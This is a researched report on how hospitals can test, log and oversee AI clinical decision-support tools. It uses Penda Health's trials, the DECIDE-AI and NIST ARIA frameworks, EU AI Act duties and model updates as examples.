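Suppose someone on the invented ward corrects the breathing rate from 14 to 24 the next morning, and the log keeps only the latest value. An investigator who reruns the software will get a high score and may wrongly conclude that the nurse and doctor ignored a warning. A language model's answer may vary from one run to the next, so rerunning it can mislead an investigator even with the original input. The hospital should therefore keep the original output.

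Recording low scores is important because people may act on them too. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians can take the absence of an alert as reassurance and check the patient less carefully. If the patient is then harmed, the incident report may mention a clinician's oversight but not the AI. They have not tested this hypothesis, but it fits what happened to the invented patient.

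Keeping most of these records is practical. Penda's managers could already view the inputs, outputs and final notes for more than 8,000 model requests a day. Reasons for overrides are harder to collect, because a busy nurse may click the first option on a list. Asking only about the most serious alerts, with a short list and a space for comments, would probably give better answers than asking every time. Staff may also hide their real reasons if managers use the log to discipline them.

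Researchers who run a silent trial should also decide beforehand whether someone will review the most serious alerts in time to help. In the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The software, running silently, had produced several red alerts recommending closer checks. Reviewing alerts this way would make the trial slightly less realistic, but it could save a patient.

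### Guidance on what to test

An international group of experts published DECIDE-AI in 2022 as a guideline for reporting early tests of AI decision support with real patients. According to El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, it emphasises clinical performance, safety, human factors, how users interact with the system, and the setting. A hospital reading a report that follows DECIDE-AI should be able to see who used the tool and how it fitted into their work. The guideline doesn't set a standard for the tool to meet, so a well-reported study can still describe a poor tool.

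In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that tests AI applications in three ways. Model testing checks what the application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it fail, and in field testing, people use it as they normally would. Comparing the results can show, for example, that a fault testers easily provoke rarely occurs in ordinary use. The first pilot used everyday tasks such as meal planning, so its results don't show how staff would respond to an alert on a hospital ward.

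Both approaches assume that someone has decided what matters in a particular workplace. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a way to make that decision before choosing any tests. An evaluation team asks the people who will use, manage or be affected by the system what concerns them. The team turns each concern into something observable, describes how the system could affect it, and notes whether it could be checked by testing the model's output or someone must watch the system in use. The result is a document called a Context Brief.

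On the invented ward, a nurse might worry that the score will make doctors less willing to come. The team could define the outcome to test as the doctor's response to a nurse's worry, and measure the time from her call to the doctor's arrival when the score is high, low or hidden. Someone would have to observe this in the hospital, because the model's output contains nothing about the doctor.

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process with a rail company that wants AI to rank job applicants. One concern is whether the tool saves staff time or creates extra work. The example shows how to write a brief, but not whether companies that write one make better decisions. The process also depends on who takes part. If the company consults only managers, the brief may omit applicants whom the tool ranks too low for staff to see.

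### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act sets several duties for high-risk systems that bear directly on finding errors:

- Logging: the system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. Providers, which supply the system, and deployers, which use it, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Oversight: the design must let people understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it. Deployers must assign this work to people with the necessary training and authority.
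- Monitoring: providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. Deployers must monitor its operation and tell the provider about risks.
- Incident reporting: providers must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 days after a death. Deployers that identify a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

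These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July delayed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits and emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, might fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

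A hospital could probably meet the general logging duty and still be unable to reconstruct a failure, because the Act doesn't explicitly require most high-risk systems to record what the screen displayed or why someone overrode the system. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short if a family complains a year later. The incident duties depend on someone recognising that the AI was involved, which may be difficult if all it did was give a reassuringly low score. For medical devices, most reports of harm will still go through the existing device rules.

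### How rare evidence from live use is

Studies like those of Penda and CONCERN are unusual. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 28 reports on AI agents in nursing and related work. Thirteen clearly described an agent that adjusted to what it found and used tools or handed work to others. Only two of those 13 evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. They found no study that tested who was accountable, or how a patient could seek redress, after an AI error.

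The count covers only agentic systems and English-language journal articles, so it excludes trials of simpler tools such as CONCERN. The count still matters to hospitals that want to buy agents, because an agent can pass an error through several steps before a nurse sees the result. The reviewers also found no evidence that these systems reduced nurses' total workload once checking and correcting were included.

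### Do models change too fast for trials?

PATH (2025), the non-profit that sponsored the randomised trial at Penda, announced the trial in March 2025. The results came out in June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). By then the model used in the trial was more than a year old. A trial with 139,000 patients would take over three years at the same recruitment rate. A hospital could reasonably question waiting for evidence about a model it can no longer buy.

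Some findings may remain useful with a newer model because they concern the work around it. Some Penda clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so even perfect advice would have come too late. If the tool is used in the same way, coaching also seems likely to remain valuable, and clinicians seem likely to still find it awkward to reverse a plan they have already explained to the patient.

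Other results need to be measured again after each change of model, including accuracy on local patients, the rate of harmful advice, the number of alerts, the response time and how far staff over-rely on the output. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for the time of their study and expect newer models to do better. But a supplier could use the same argument to dismiss every disappointing trial, so it should have to show what the new version improves.

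The hospital could test some updates without a new randomised trial by running the new model silently beside the old one and having doctors review the cases where the two models disagree. If the models disagreed on 5% of a network's 1,000 daily visits, doctors would have 50 cases a day to review, or they could review a sample. If the new model passed, a few wards could use it first while managers watched the alert count and overrides. A new trial would be worth running if the new model made a different kind of decision, acted without approval or clearly changed how staff worked.

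Which findings hold after a change of model is still largely untested. The two Penda studies used different releases of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) and the later trial report. They can't settle the question because they also differed in the support they gave clinicians and the outcomes they measured. Penda built AI Consult so that engineers can easily replace the model, which would make a direct test possible. Penda could randomly assign clinicians the old or the new model in the same interface, then compare how often they follow good advice and reject bad advice.
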